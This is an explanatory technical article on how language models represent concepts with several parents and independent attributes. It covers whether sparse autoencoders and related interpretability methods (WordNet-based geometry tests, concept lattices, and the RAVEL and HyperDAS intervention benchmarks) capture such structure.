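# Concepts with several parents and independent attributes in language models, and whether hierarchical sparse autoencoders can represent them

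## What does it mean for a concept to have several parents or independent attributes?

A concept has several parents when it falls directly under more than one broader concept. A puppy, for example, is both a dog and a young animal, and neither of those is a kind of the other. Attributes are independent when one can change without the others, as a car's colour can change without its size. Neither arrangement fits a tree, in which each concept has only one parent. Lexicographers, librarians and builders of knowledge bases met both problems decades ago. The same problems now arise in research on large language models, because researchers break the models' internal states into thousands of separate concepts and want to organise them.

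### Sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, each token has an activation vector, a long list of numbers that later layers operate on. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) studies, among others, a small four-layer model with 768 numbers in each vector; large models have thousands. A single number rarely corresponds to one concept, so researchers look for concepts in directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list.

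A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns such directions from a large sample of activation vectors. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes

f(x) = σ(W x + c)

where W is a matrix of learned weights, c is a learned offset, and σ is a function that sets negative values, and in many designs weak ones too, to zero. Each entry of f(x) is the activation of one latent, and a latent is active on a token when its entry is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

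x̂ = b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_M(x) d_M

Here b is another learned offset, M is the number of latents, and d₁ to d_M are their decoder directions, the vectors that the latents add to the reconstruction x̂ when they are active. These directions make up the dictionary. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum and gives every direction a length of one, so a latent's strength on a token depends only on its activation. M is normally much larger than the number of entries in x.

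Training aims to keep the squared distance between x and x̂ small while activating only a few latents on each token, and these aims conflict. Some SAEs get their sparsity from a penalty on the size of the activations. A TopK SAE keeps exactly K latents per token and sets the rest to zero. For their larger experiments, Bussmann and colleagues used BatchTopK, which keeps the B × K largest activations in a batch of B tokens, so one token may use more than K latents and another fewer. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one token. At an L0 of 40, the decoder adds up an average of 40 directions per token.

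Suppose that an SAE has learned one latent each for "dog", "young animal" and "puppy". On a token about a puppy, the reconstruction then contains

f_dog d_dog + f_young d_young + f_puppy d_puppy

among its terms, and the last of these supplies whatever the other two leave out. (If they leave out nothing, because the model represents a puppy simply as a dog plus youth, a "puppy" latent is superfluous. Shen and colleagues accept a latent as a child only if adding it to its parents lowers the reconstruction error by a set margin.) Nothing in the formula limits the number of broader latents that can be active alongside a narrower one. Addition is indifferent to the shape of the hierarchy. The limits come from the sparsity rule, which makes every extra active latent costly, and from whatever structure a designer builds into the dictionary.

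### Trees, graphs and facets

In a tree, each concept has at most one direct parent, so only one path leads from it to the top. In a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a concept may have several direct parents, as long as no chain of parents leads back to the concept it started from. Every tree is a DAG, but a DAG in which "puppy" sits under both "dog" and "young animal" is not a tree.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, define a concept hierarchy as a directed acyclic graph (DAG) for this reason, and they add two conditions that restrict what counts as a parent. First, a broad concept links directly to a narrower one only if no indirect path connects them, so "animal" is not a parent of "puppy" because "dog" lies between them. Second, the parent should be active whenever the child is, which they call activation implication.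 They measure this as P(parent active | child active), which could more plainly be called activation coverage.

A facet is an attribute, such as colour or size, whose values combine with many categories and with the values of other attributes. A category implies its parents, so every puppy is a dog. Facets differ from parents because we can't infer a thing's colour from the fact that it is a dog, or infer whether it is a dog from the fact that it is red.

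### Joint parents and alternative parents

The phrase "multiple parents" runs together two relations that behave quite differently in a dictionary. Call two broader concepts A and B the joint parents of a child when both are present every time the child is:

P(A and B | child) = 1

Every puppy is a dog and every puppy is a young animal, so "dog" and "young animal" are joint parents of "puppy". A and B are alternative parents when the child can occur under either of them and neither is always there:

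P(A | child) < 1 and P(B | child) < 1, although P(A or B | child) can still be 1

"Red" is the standard example. Suppose that in some collection of texts only fruit and vehicles are ever red, fruit in 40 per cent of the cases and vehicles in the other 60. Then P(fruit | red) is 0.4, P(vehicle | red) is 0.6, and exactly one of the two is present whenever red is. Ordinary text has many more red things, and some of them belong to no category in a given dictionary, so in practice the probability that at least one of the dictionary's categories is present, given red, may be less than 1.

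"Fruit" is not a generalisation of "red", and the link fails the condition of Grandien and colleagues on more than half of the red tokens in the example. "Red fruit" does belong under "fruit", and it has both "red" and "fruit" as joint parents. If a tree places "red" beneath "fruit", that node really stands for "red fruit", and the tree needs another node for "red vehicle" elsewhere. These nodes are copies, meaning several units that stand for the same concept in different parts of a structure.

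Real latents are noisy, so no conditional probability is exactly 1, and measuring coverage one parent at a time can mislead. Two proposed parents that each cover 90 per cent of a child's activations are active together on at least 80 per cent of them, which is close to the joint case. Two that each cover 50 per cent could be active together on half of the child's activations or on none, and we can't tell which from the separate figures. Shen and colleagues therefore set their threshold on the probability that all the proposed parents are active at once, given that the child is active.

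A dictionary design may allow a concept to have several parents but rule out independent attributes, or the reverse. A "puppy" latent requires two broader latents to be active above it on the same token, while a "red" latent must be usable under different categories on different tokens.

### Older answers to the same problem

Multiple inheritance, in which a concept inherits properties from several broader ones, is about as old as the semantic network, a graph of concepts that a computer can reason over. According to the historical survey *Semantic Networks*, Margaret Masterman arranged 100 primitive concept types in 1961 in a lattice, a kind of graph that lets a type inherit from several supertypes. Multiple inheritance can produce contradictions. For example, Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, so a program that classifies Richard Nixon as both inherits conflicting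 answers about whether he is a pacifist. This conflict can't arise in a tree, where each concept has only one parent.

The best-documented large example is WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and links each set to its hypernyms, the broader concepts directly above it. "Puppy" has two hypernyms, "dog" and "pup, whelp", in the Open English WordNet entry shown on DanNet's *puppy* page. Such entries are uncommon. In *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, Koeva and Hristov (2023) found that 1,421 of the 82,114 noun entries in WordNet 3.0 (1.7 per cent) have more than one hypernym, and all but 34 of those have exactly two. Devitt and Vogel give a figure of 2.28 per cent for an earlier version in *The Topology of WordNet*.

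These percentages understate how far the structure is from a tree. "Person" has two hypernyms, "organism" and "causal agent", so every kind of person below it has two lines of ancestors, even if its own entry has only one parent. WordNet's noun hierarchy also leaves out most attributes, since it has no entry for a small red car. But some of the second links do not mark a second parent in any useful sense. Koeva and Hristov found "helium" linked to both "noble gas" and "chemical element", although "chemical element" is already above "noble gas". In *Measuring and Improving the Quality of World Knowledge Extracted From WordNet*, Kaplan and Schubert (2001) examined a random sample of fifty entries with several hypernyms and judged that seven did not express membership in all of them. "Eaglet" passed because an eaglet is both an eagle and a young bird. "Fibrous tissue" failed because its hypernyms,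 "animal tissue" and "plant tissue", are alternatives, although WordNet uses the same kind of link for alternative parents as for joint ones.

EuroWordNet, a multilingual relative of WordNet from the 1990s, labels the links to address this ambiguity. In its *General Documentation*, a spoon is both a container and a piece of cutlery (a conjunction), while an albino is an animal, a human or a plant (a disjunction). The documentation also gives an example of copying, though it concerns parts and wholes rather than kinds. WordNet 1.5 had one sense of "door" for buildings and another for cars, whereas EuroWordNet could keep a single "door" with disjunctive links to "car", "room" and "airplane".

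Koeva and Hristov instead wanted a WordNet with one hypernym per entry, so that properties would pass down the hierarchy without ambiguity. They treat exclusive and joint parents differently, which matters for SAEs. When the parents are exclusive alternatives, they favour separate entries, which amounts to copying the concept. For example, the existing "albino" is a person, so an albino animal would need another concept. When the parents are joint, they keep one as the true hypernym and usually turn the other into a different sort of relation, so the second parent becomes something close to a value on a facet. In their provisional counts, the two most common changes were re-labelling links as "function" (431) and as "characteristic" (388).

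Which parent to keep is often unclear. Hristov (2025), in *Large Language Models for Lexical Resource Enhancement*, asked four language models to choose the best single hypernym for 1,339 of these entries. Their choices matched the manual ones only 45 to 54 per cent of the time, which is about as good as guessing, since most entries have two candidates. The models agreed with one another more often, 53 to 78 per cent of the time. They were small, compressed models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the concepts themselves, but it does suggest that choosing a single parent, as a tree requires, is partly a matter of convention.

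Librarians developed a more radical solution, faceted classification. A conventional catalogue is enumerative, meaning that it lists every subject in advance, each in its own place. In 1933 the Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan published an early faceted scheme, the Colon Classification. A cataloguer using it picks values from several lists, called facets, and joins them with punctuation marks to form a book's class. Ranganathan's facets were personality (the most specific subject), matter, energy, space and time. A period or region appears once, on its own list, and can be combined with any subject.

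### The running example

Take texts that mention one entity at a time and describe it in four respects. The entity has a type, with ten possible values such as "dog", "apple" and "car"; a colour, with eight; a size, which is small, medium or large; and a sentiment, meaning the attitude of the text towards it, which is positive, neutral or negative. Each entity has exactly one value in each respect, and the four vary independently in the statistical sense, so that their probabilities multiply:

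P(dog, red, small, positive) = P(dog) × P(red) × P(small) × P(positive)

This is an idealisation, because texts mention red apples far more often than blue ones. The definition of a facet requires only the weaker condition that the values combine freely.

If the ten types are equally common, P(dog | red) is 0.1, and the same is true for every other type. "Red" then has ten alternative parents, each with a coverage of one tenth, while P(some type | red) is 1. If colour is at the top of the hierarchy instead, "dog" has eight alternative parents, and nothing in the data favours one order over the other. If "puppy" is added beneath both "dog" and "young animal", it has joint parents.

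An SAE trained on such data can fail in several known ways, which Bussmann and colleagues illustrate. In feature splitting, several specialised latents replace a general one, as when latents for commas, periods and question marks replace a single punctuation latent. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing in some cases where it should. For example, a latent for female names stops firing on "Lily" once a more specific latent covers that name. In feature composition, independent concepts such as "red" and "triangle" merge into a single "red triangle" latent, so that one latent is active instead of two.

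Designers have responded by building hierarchy into the dictionary. In a nested dictionary, the first group of latents must reconstruct the input on its own, and so must each larger group that contains it. In a tree-gated dictionary, a latent can be active only if its one assigned parent is active. Both designs are based on the relation between general and specific concepts, and neither "red" nor "puppy" fits that relation in its simplest form. Such dictionaries may still be able to give each concept one latent, with a single "puppy" under both of its parents and a single "red" for all ten types, or they may have to store copies. Copies take up room, and a researcher who wants to find "red" in a model's activations, or suppress it, has to locate all of them.

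## Do language model activations follow a single tree of categories?

Much of the case for a hierarchy inside language models rests on one geometric result. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) defines a category such as "animal" as a vector, and proves that the difference between a narrower category's vector and a broader one's is perpendicular to the broader one's vector. Some designers of tree-shaped SAEs have since drawn on this geometry. The definitions don't require categories to form a tree, and in experiments so far, researchers have mostly removed second parents before measuring anything.

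### A category as a vector

The result concerns the last step of a language model, where the model turns its final activation vector, ℓ, into a probability for every possible next token. Each token y has a vector of its own, g(y), known as its unembedding. For any two tokens,

log [P(y₁) / P(y₀)] = ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If we add some vector v to ℓ, the log-odds shift by v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)), whatever the text was.

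Every category w has a set Y(w) of tokens that belong to it, so Y(mammal) contains "dog" and "cats". A category z is subordinate to w if Y(z) is a subset of Y(w). The vector v_w represents w if adding it to ℓ makes the words in Y(w) more likely and leaves other concepts alone. In particular, a push towards "animal" must not change the odds of a mammal against a bird. That is only possible if every animal word has the same dot product with v_animal, and with a suitable choice of length and origin this gives

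v_w · g(y) = |v_w|² if y belongs to w, and 0 if it does not

"Cat" is then exactly as much an animal as "dog" is. (Park and colleagues expect a trained model to satisfy this only approximately.)

The orthogonality follows from the same requirement. The difference v_mammal − v_animal separates mammals from other animals, and a push towards "animal" must not affect that distinction, so

v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0

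The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a vector at right angles to it. Sibling categories form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. If the vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" ended on one straight line, moving an activation along that line to make fish more likely would also change the odds of mammals against birds. The argument assumes that the siblings are mutually exclusive and that the model can give them any combination of probabilities.

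### The WordNet test

To test the theory, Park and colleagues estimated vectors for WordNet categories in Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2,048 numbers in each vector. They kept the categories with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, which left 593 for nouns and 364 for verbs. They used 70 per cent of each category's words to find a direction along which the category's words have large and nearly equal projections. On the scale they used, the theory predicts a projection of 1 for members of the category and 0 for everything else. The held-out 30 per cent had projections close to 1, and random words had projections close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the projections of the held-out words also fell to about 0.

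They also tried the pushes that the definition describes. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. It changed the log-odds between mammal and reptile words by an average of −0.06. These averages fit the theory, but the standard deviation across mammal–reptile pairs was 1.22, so the odds for a typical pair still shifted by a factor of about three.

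The main test was the cosine between each parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference, which should be 0. It was close to 0 for the WordNet categories and far from 0 when a random category replaced the parent. But the shuffled vectors also gave values near 0. To see why, suppose the word vectors are random, which makes them nearly orthogonal in a space of this size, and each has squared length L. If we estimate a category by the mean of its words, a parent with n words has squared length L/n. A child containing m of those words has a dot product with the parent of mL/(mn), which is also L/n. The parent's dot product with the child-minus-parent difference is therefore close to 0 for any subset of any set of words, regardless of meaning.

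*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a blog post responding to the version of the paper shown at a 2024 workshop, makes the broader objection that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, "even at places where it really should not". For a relevant control in the conference version, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70 per cent of the words for each category, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors and moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. Shuffling turns every WordNet category into a nonsense category, so this control answers a good part of the objection. It also means that only the version with separate samples counts as evidence.

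The results were mostly the same for LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. But the orthogonality depends on a transformation called whitening, which rescales the space so that the token vectors vary equally in all directions. When the vectors were only centred and compared using the ordinary dot product, the cosines were no longer near 0. An SAE normally minimises ordinary squared distance, often at a middle layer, so its decoder directions may not be orthogonal in the same way even if the theory is correct.

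For words with several hypernyms, Park and colleagues used only one parent to compute the difference between child and parent. Only the orthogonality test omits the other parents. They still affect the estimates because Y(w) contains every word below w by any route, so a word for a young dog counts towards both "dog" and "young". The part of the hierarchy that they display has "young", "domestic animal" and "chordate" under "animal". These categories overlap, since a puppy can belong to all three, so the simplex result does not apply to them as a group.

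### Two parents at once

Their definition of a subordinate category is a subset relation, and one set can be a subset of two others when neither of those contains the other. So the definition already allows joint parents. If C has the joint parents A and B, the theorem applies once to each:

v_A · (v_C − v_A) = 0, which means v_A · v_C = |v_A|²

v_B · (v_C − v_B) = 0, which means v_B · v_C = |v_B|²

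Geometrically, v_C must lie on two flat surfaces, one passing through the tip of v_A perpendicular to v_A, and the other passing through the tip of v_B perpendicular to v_B. These surfaces meet unless v_A and v_B point along the same line. In Gemma-2B, each parent removes one of the 2,048 dimensions in which v_C can vary, leaving 2,046.

Here is a small example with four dimensions:

v_animal = (1, 0, 0, 0)

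v_dog = (1, 2, 0, 0)

v_young = (1, 0, 1, 0)

v_puppy = (1, 2, 1, 2)

Subtracting "dog" from "puppy" leaves (0, 0, 1, 2), whose dot product with v_dog is 0. Subtracting "young" from "puppy" leaves (0, 2, 0, 2), whose dot product with v_young is also 0. Subtracting "animal" from any of the other three likewise leaves a vector orthogonal to "animal". Every condition holds even though the structure is a diamond, in which "puppy" has two parents that share a parent. Orthogonality between parents and children is therefore no evidence that a model's categories form a tree.

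Without the last entry of v_puppy, "puppy" would simply be a dog plus youth, and the orthogonality conditions would still hold. But the vector would then give the wrong reading for "poodle", which is a dog and not a young animal. The readings that the theory requires for "animal", "dog" and "young" fix the first three entries of the poodle's token vector at (1, 2, −1). Its dot product with (1, 2, 1, 0) is 4, whereas the theory requires 0 because a poodle is not a puppy. When v_puppy includes its fourth entry, a value of −2 in the same position of the poodle's vector brings the total to 0. So in the exact theory, a category with joint parents needs a component of its own whenever the vocabulary contains words like "poodle". Whether real models have such a component has to be tested.

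The example also shows where a single-parent description goes wrong. Park and colleagues point out that the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap heavily, which could make them hard for an SAE to separate, and they suggest working with differences such as v_mammal − v_animal instead. With two parents, "child minus parent" has no single meaning. The puppy-minus-dog difference still contains youth, and the puppy-minus-young difference still contains everything distinctive about dogs. To isolate what is special to puppies we have to remove both parents and add back "animal", which they share:

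v_puppy − v_dog − v_young + v_animal = (0, 0, 0, 2)

A tree that records only "dog" as the parent would store youth inside "puppy", and store it again inside "kitten" and "calf".

The theorem places no parent-and-child condition on alternative parents such as "red" and "fruit", because "red" is not a subset of "fruit". If the two can vary freely, then under the theory their vectors are orthogonal (v_red · v_fruit = 0), whereas a joint parent has a large positive dot product with its child. The next section covers tests on entities of whether models keep attributes such as colour separate from type in this way.

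Running the orthogonality test on second parents would be easy, but the sample would be small. If 1.7 per cent of the 593 noun categories have several hypernyms, as in WordNet overall, only about ten have a second parent. The subset arithmetic applies to any parent, so the test would also need separate word samples for each category and a comparison with random parents.

### An explanation from co-occurrence

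Park and colleagues derived their geometry from what a useful representation ought to do. A simpler explanation comes from Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. For words i and j they use the statistic

M_ij = 2 (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j)

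where P_ij is the probability that the two words appear near each other, here within 16 words in English Wikipedia, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. M is 0 for words that meet only by chance. On average it falls off roughly exponentially with d, the number of WordNet links between the two words, and their fitted curve is

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 d)

so each extra link cuts the statistic by about 71 per cent.

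This matters for geometry because the leading eigenvectors of M approximately determine the vectors of word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. These eigenvectors correspond to the principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. Nava and Wyart proved what the components look like when the hierarchy is a perfect binary tree, in which every branching point has two identical branches. For example, "organism" might divide into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The first component depends only on a word's level in the tree. The second gives plants one sign and animals the other. The third and fourth separate flowers from trees and birds from fish, but each may mix the two splits because they are equally strong.

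The proof relies on symmetry. It assigns positive values to the words in one branch and matching negative values to the words in the other. Any word outside the two branches is equally far from matching words in each, so their contributions cancel, and each split can be analysed separately from the rest of the tree. A split near the top involves more words, and its leading eigenvalue is at least as large as that of a split further down, so the coarse distinctions come first.

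They began with 17,566 nouns that appear both in WordNet and as single tokens in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. After they filtered for ambiguity, 11,735 word-meaning pairs remained. They then sampled perfect binary trees of 15 words, with three levels below the root. Only 21 words in the hierarchy could be the root of such a tree, and they sampled up to 5,000 trees from each root. They measured how much the leading components of the actual word vectors overlapped with the predicted ones. The overlap was well above that for shuffled words, both in word2vec and in Gemma-2B's unembeddings. With trees of seven words, for which 144 roots qualified, the overlap for most roots also exceeded a stricter baseline, in which they shuffled the words only within each tree.

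They then ran Park and colleagues' orthogonality test on vectors built only from the fitted curve. The cosines between a parent and its child-minus-parent difference were again close to 0, but not exactly 0 even with no noise in the model. Nava and Wyart conclude that the near-orthogonality needs no mechanism specific to hierarchies and could be a by-product of which words occur together. This weakens the case for building exact right angles into a dictionary, though a language model could still use the geometry even if it is a by-product.

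### What the symmetric trees leave out

To prepare this data, Nava and Wyart converted WordNet's hierarchy into a tree by keeping only the parent that puts each entry deepest below the root, with ties settled alphabetically. In WordNet, the path from "animal" to "dog" passes through "chordate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and is longer than the path through "young". "Puppy" therefore stays under "dog" and loses its link to young animals. In many other cases, the rule probably also favours zoological parents over parents that express age or use, because biological classification has so many levels.

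The experiment also samples only trees with exactly two branches at each branching point and no word with two parents. It therefore tests only whether the parts of WordNet that can be arranged as a symmetric tree look like one in the vectors, and to a fair extent they do. The larger structure could still contain many concepts with several parents, since we can get a tree from almost any DAG by ignoring some of its links.

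Nava and Wyart's curve could be used for a sharper test. In the tree, "puppy" is at least three links from "young" (up to "dog", up to "animal" and down to "young"), even if we skip all the levels in between. If "young" were a direct parent of "puppy", the distance would be one. The predicted value of M is about 0.05 at a distance of three and 0.57 at a distance of one, a twelvefold difference. Comparing these predictions with the actual co-occurrence of such pairs would show whether the second link affects co-occurrence in text. The average curves can't show this, because fewer than 2 per cent of entries have a second parent. We would therefore expect the roughly exponential decline that Nava and Wyart found both in the original graph and in their tree.

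A second link would also break the symmetry that the proof relies on. If "puppy" is close to "young" and its counterpart in the other branch is not, their contributions no longer cancel, and the split between dogs and other animals mixes with the split between young and adult. Nava and Wyart treat irregular trees as disturbances of the ideal case, and a few extra links might be no more disruptive than those irregularities. But an attribute such as youth, which applies to dozens of species, would add a systematic pattern that could well have its own principal component.

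Most of this evidence comes from unembeddings, which are fixed vectors for single tokens, while SAEs work on activations in context. Nava and Wyart also tested activations from the middle layers of Gemma-2B and a small Llama model, using one word as the whole prompt. These activations still matched the predicted tree better than the baselines did, but much less closely than the unembeddings did. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, also studied intermediate layers and included names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category of baseball players. Activations also change with context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how the vectors of about 1,000 words moved when the prompt changed, for example from a neutral phrase to one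 about the word's category. Across the models they tested, the most common direction of movement accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation. They also argue that co-occurrence can't fully explain the geometry that different models share, which seems to conflict with a purely statistical explanation, although they did not test hierarchies.

### Concept lattices

Formal concept analysis is a branch of mathematics in which concepts normally have several parents. It starts from a table that marks which objects have which attributes. A formal concept pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes, where the attributes are exactly those that all the objects share and the objects are exactly those that have all the attributes. One concept lies below another if its objects are a subset of the other's. This ordering is a lattice, which means that any two concepts have a most specific concept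 above both and a most general concept below both.

Suppose the objects are a puppy, a poodle, a kitten and a cow, and the attributes are "barks" and "is young". This gives four formal concepts. The top concept contains all four animals, which have neither attribute in common. Below it are the barkers (puppy and poodle) and the young animals (puppy and kitten). The bottom concept contains only the puppy, which has both attributes. It has two direct parents, and these follow from which animals have which attributes, without anyone drawing a hierarchy.

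Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, argue that masked language models, which learn to fill in blanks in a text, learn such a table implicitly. To extract it, they use sentences with two blanks, such as "___ is an animal that can ___". They put an attribute in the second blank and read off the probability that the model gives to each animal in the first. They repeat this with several sentence patterns, combine the results by taking the average or the maximum, put the logarithms on a scale from 0 to 1, and mark every entry above a threshold (0.5 in their illustration). Standard methods then turn the marked table into a lattice.

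Some of the resulting concepts have no name. For example, birds that both swim and hunt form a concept if the table contains such birds, even though English has no common word for them. Xiong and Staab built three datasets to evaluate the method and report that the results support their hypothesis. They also show that if sentences were generated by filling patterns with true pairs of objects and attributes, the original table could be recovered from enough of them. Their simplest algorithm counts how often an object and an attribute appear together. Nava and Wyart use similar data, but their analysis produces a tree rather than a lattice.

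The difference lies mostly in the methods. Formal concept analysis returns a lattice from any table, even a random one, just as assigning one parent to every entry returns a tree from any DAG. The several parents in the lattice are therefore not a discovery about the model. The table can be right or wrong, depending on whether the model gives high probability to the true pairs, and a different threshold would change which concepts exist. The probabilities also come from the model's output, so a correct table would show that the model has the information needed for several parents, but not how its activations store it.

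A lattice handles alternative parents well. In the running example of entities with ten types, eight colours, three sizes and three sentiments, "red" sits directly below the top of the lattice and has no parent among the types. "Red dog" has both "red" and "dog" as parents, and a fully described entity, such as a small red dog in a positive text, has four direct parents, one for each value that we could leave out. But the lattice is large. A concept can specify or leave open each of the four attributes, which gives 11 × 9 × 4 × 4 = 1,584 concepts, plus an empty one at the bottom for contradictory descriptions. All of them are combinations of 24 values, so a dictionary with one latent per value could represent each concept by activating up to four latents together, provided that the model stores the values separately.

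## Are an entity's attributes stored on separate axes?

Current experiments suggest that an entity's attributes are only partly stored on separate axes. For many attributes, researchers can find a part of the activation vector that they can edit to change one attribute while mostly leaving the others alone. The separation is rarely clean, and several methods fail to separate some pairs, such as a city's latitude and longitude. How we interpret these results depends on what we mean by "separate".

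### Three senses of independence

Two attributes are statistically independent if knowing the value of one does not help us predict the other. They are geometrically independent if the model stores them in subspaces at right angles. (A subspace contains every vector we can build by scaling and adding a few chosen directions, and an axis is a subspace built from just one direction.) They are causally independent if we can change the model's representation of one attribute without affecting its answers about the other.

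These can come apart. Suppose that an entity is either red (c = 1) or blue (c = −1) and either large (s = 1) or small (s = −1), with all four combinations equally common. The model stores the pair as

x = c u + s v, with u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8)

Colour and size are statistically independent here, but the cosine between their axes is 0.6, so they are not geometrically independent. Later layers can still read each of them exactly:

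c = x · (1, −0.75) and s = x · (0, 1.25)

Adding a multiple of u changes the colour reading but not the size reading, so the attributes are causally independent even though their axes overlap.

However, experiments usually copy part of the vector from one entity to another instead of adding a known direction. Suppose we take a large red entity, (1.6, 0.8), and copy the component along u from a small red one, (0.4, −0.8). The result is (0.4, 0.8), which has a colour reading of −0.2, a weak blue, although both entities were red. Overlapping axes can therefore make attributes look entangled in a swap even if the model reads them separately.

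Storing two attributes in orthogonal directions doesn't guarantee that they are causally independent either. If later layers compute a city's continent from its country, changing the country also changes the continent. Attributes that are statistically dependent may still be causally separable. Paris is always in Europe, but an intervention might make a model output Asia as its continent and still output France as its country.

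### The RAVEL benchmark

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard causal test. Its dataset has 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations, and each type has its own list of attributes. For cities these are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and timezone.

The test uses an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the model on a base prompt, such as "Paris is in the continent of", and a source prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city". The experimenter then copies one part of the activation vector at the last token of "Tokyo" into the vector at the last token of "Paris", and lets the model continue the base prompt. If the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the copied part encodes the continent. The experimenter then repeats the intervention with the base prompt "People in Paris speak". If the model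 still answers "French", the copied part does not encode the language.

This gives two scores for each attribute:

Cause = share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute

Iso = share of swaps after which the model keeps the base's value for another attribute, averaged over the other attributes

The Disentangle score is the mean of the isolation and causal effect scores. An intervention that changed nothing would have almost perfect isolation and almost no causal effect, so it would score about 50 per cent, which is a useful baseline for the scores below.

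The methods differ in how they choose the part to copy. Principal component analysis (PCA) and the SAE find their directions without labels, and a simple classifier then selects the components or latents that best predict the attribute. An adversarial probe looks for the directions whose removal does most to stop a classifier from predicting it. Differential binary masking (DBM) selects individual entries of the vector, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace. Both of these train on the outcomes of swaps. In DAS, the new vector is

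h_base + WᵀW (h_source − h_base)

where the rows of W are k orthogonal directions of length one, and training adjusts them until the swap produces the source's value. The ordinary version optimises only Cause. Huang and colleagues added multi-task versions, MDBM and MDAS, which also penalise changes to the other attributes.

They tested all of these on Llama2-7B, a Meta model with 4,096 numbers in each vector, using 2,800 entities about which the model usually answered correctly. In the table, "new entities" means tests on entities absent from training, and "new prompts" means tests on familiar entities in unfamiliar sentences.

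| Method | New entities (%) | New prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE did no better than doing nothing. This is weak evidence against SAEs in general, because this one had only 16,384 latents and its reconstruction errors entered the model along with the swap. Another reason is that a classifier chose the latents by how well they predicted an attribute, and these may not be the latents the model uses.

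Multi-task training makes DAS better at separating a city's country from its other attributes. On new cities, the DAS subspace changed the country in 83.8 per cent of swaps but preserved the other attributes in only 30.1 per cent. MDAS changed the country less often, in 65.6 per cent, but preserved the others in 82.7 per cent. So there is a subspace that carries the country with much less of everything else, but ordinary DAS isn't trained to find it. The experimenter chooses how to balance changing one attribute against preserving the others. For example, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies MDAS to the language of cities in Llama-3.1-8B, with five times as many pairs that test the language as other pairs.

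No supervised method could separate certain pairs of attributes. Swapping the country tended to change the language as well, as expected, since one usually predicts the other. Latitude and longitude were just as hard to separate, although Huang and colleagues chose them as a weakly correlated pair. Both are numbers in a similar range, and the model may use some of the same mechanisms for both. Language and continent could be separated even though they are correlated. The correlation between two attributes is therefore a poor guide to whether one can be changed in the model without changing the other.

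Scores were lowest for verbs. On new verbs, MDAS scored 49.5 per cent, again no better than doing nothing. The attributes include the past tense and the third-person singular, which both depend on the verb's spelling. A model that already represents "walk" would gain little from storing "walked" and "walks" separately.

Even the successful results don't establish that attributes lie on separate axes, because MDAS scores measure causal separation and leave the geometry mostly undetermined. Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions, and the larger ones usually scored higher. Six subspaces of 2,048 dimensions can't all be orthogonal in a 4,096-dimensional space. MDAS also learns each attribute's subspace separately, without requiring it to be orthogonal to the others.

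### Newer models

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Llama3-8B in *HyperDAS*. MDAS averaged 76.0 per cent over the five entity types, while their own method, also called HyperDAS, averaged 84.7 per cent. HyperDAS uses a second network that takes a description such as "the country of a city", selects which tokens to swap and constructs a subspace. For verbs, HyperDAS had a Cause score of 93.0 and an Iso score of 98.9.

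HyperDAS's high scores call for some caution because it can read an attribute from one token and write it into a different one. Its best version usually read from the last token of a name and wrote into the second-last. If a model kept an attribute in one place, reading and writing should both work there. A symmetric version, which has to treat the two prompts alike, averaged 76.9, barely above MDAS, and its Cause score for verbs fell to 42.3. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful method can add information to a model instead of interpreting it, so they restricted the design. Their results also support the earlier finding on coordinates, since HyperDAS learned very similar subspaces for latitude and longitude.

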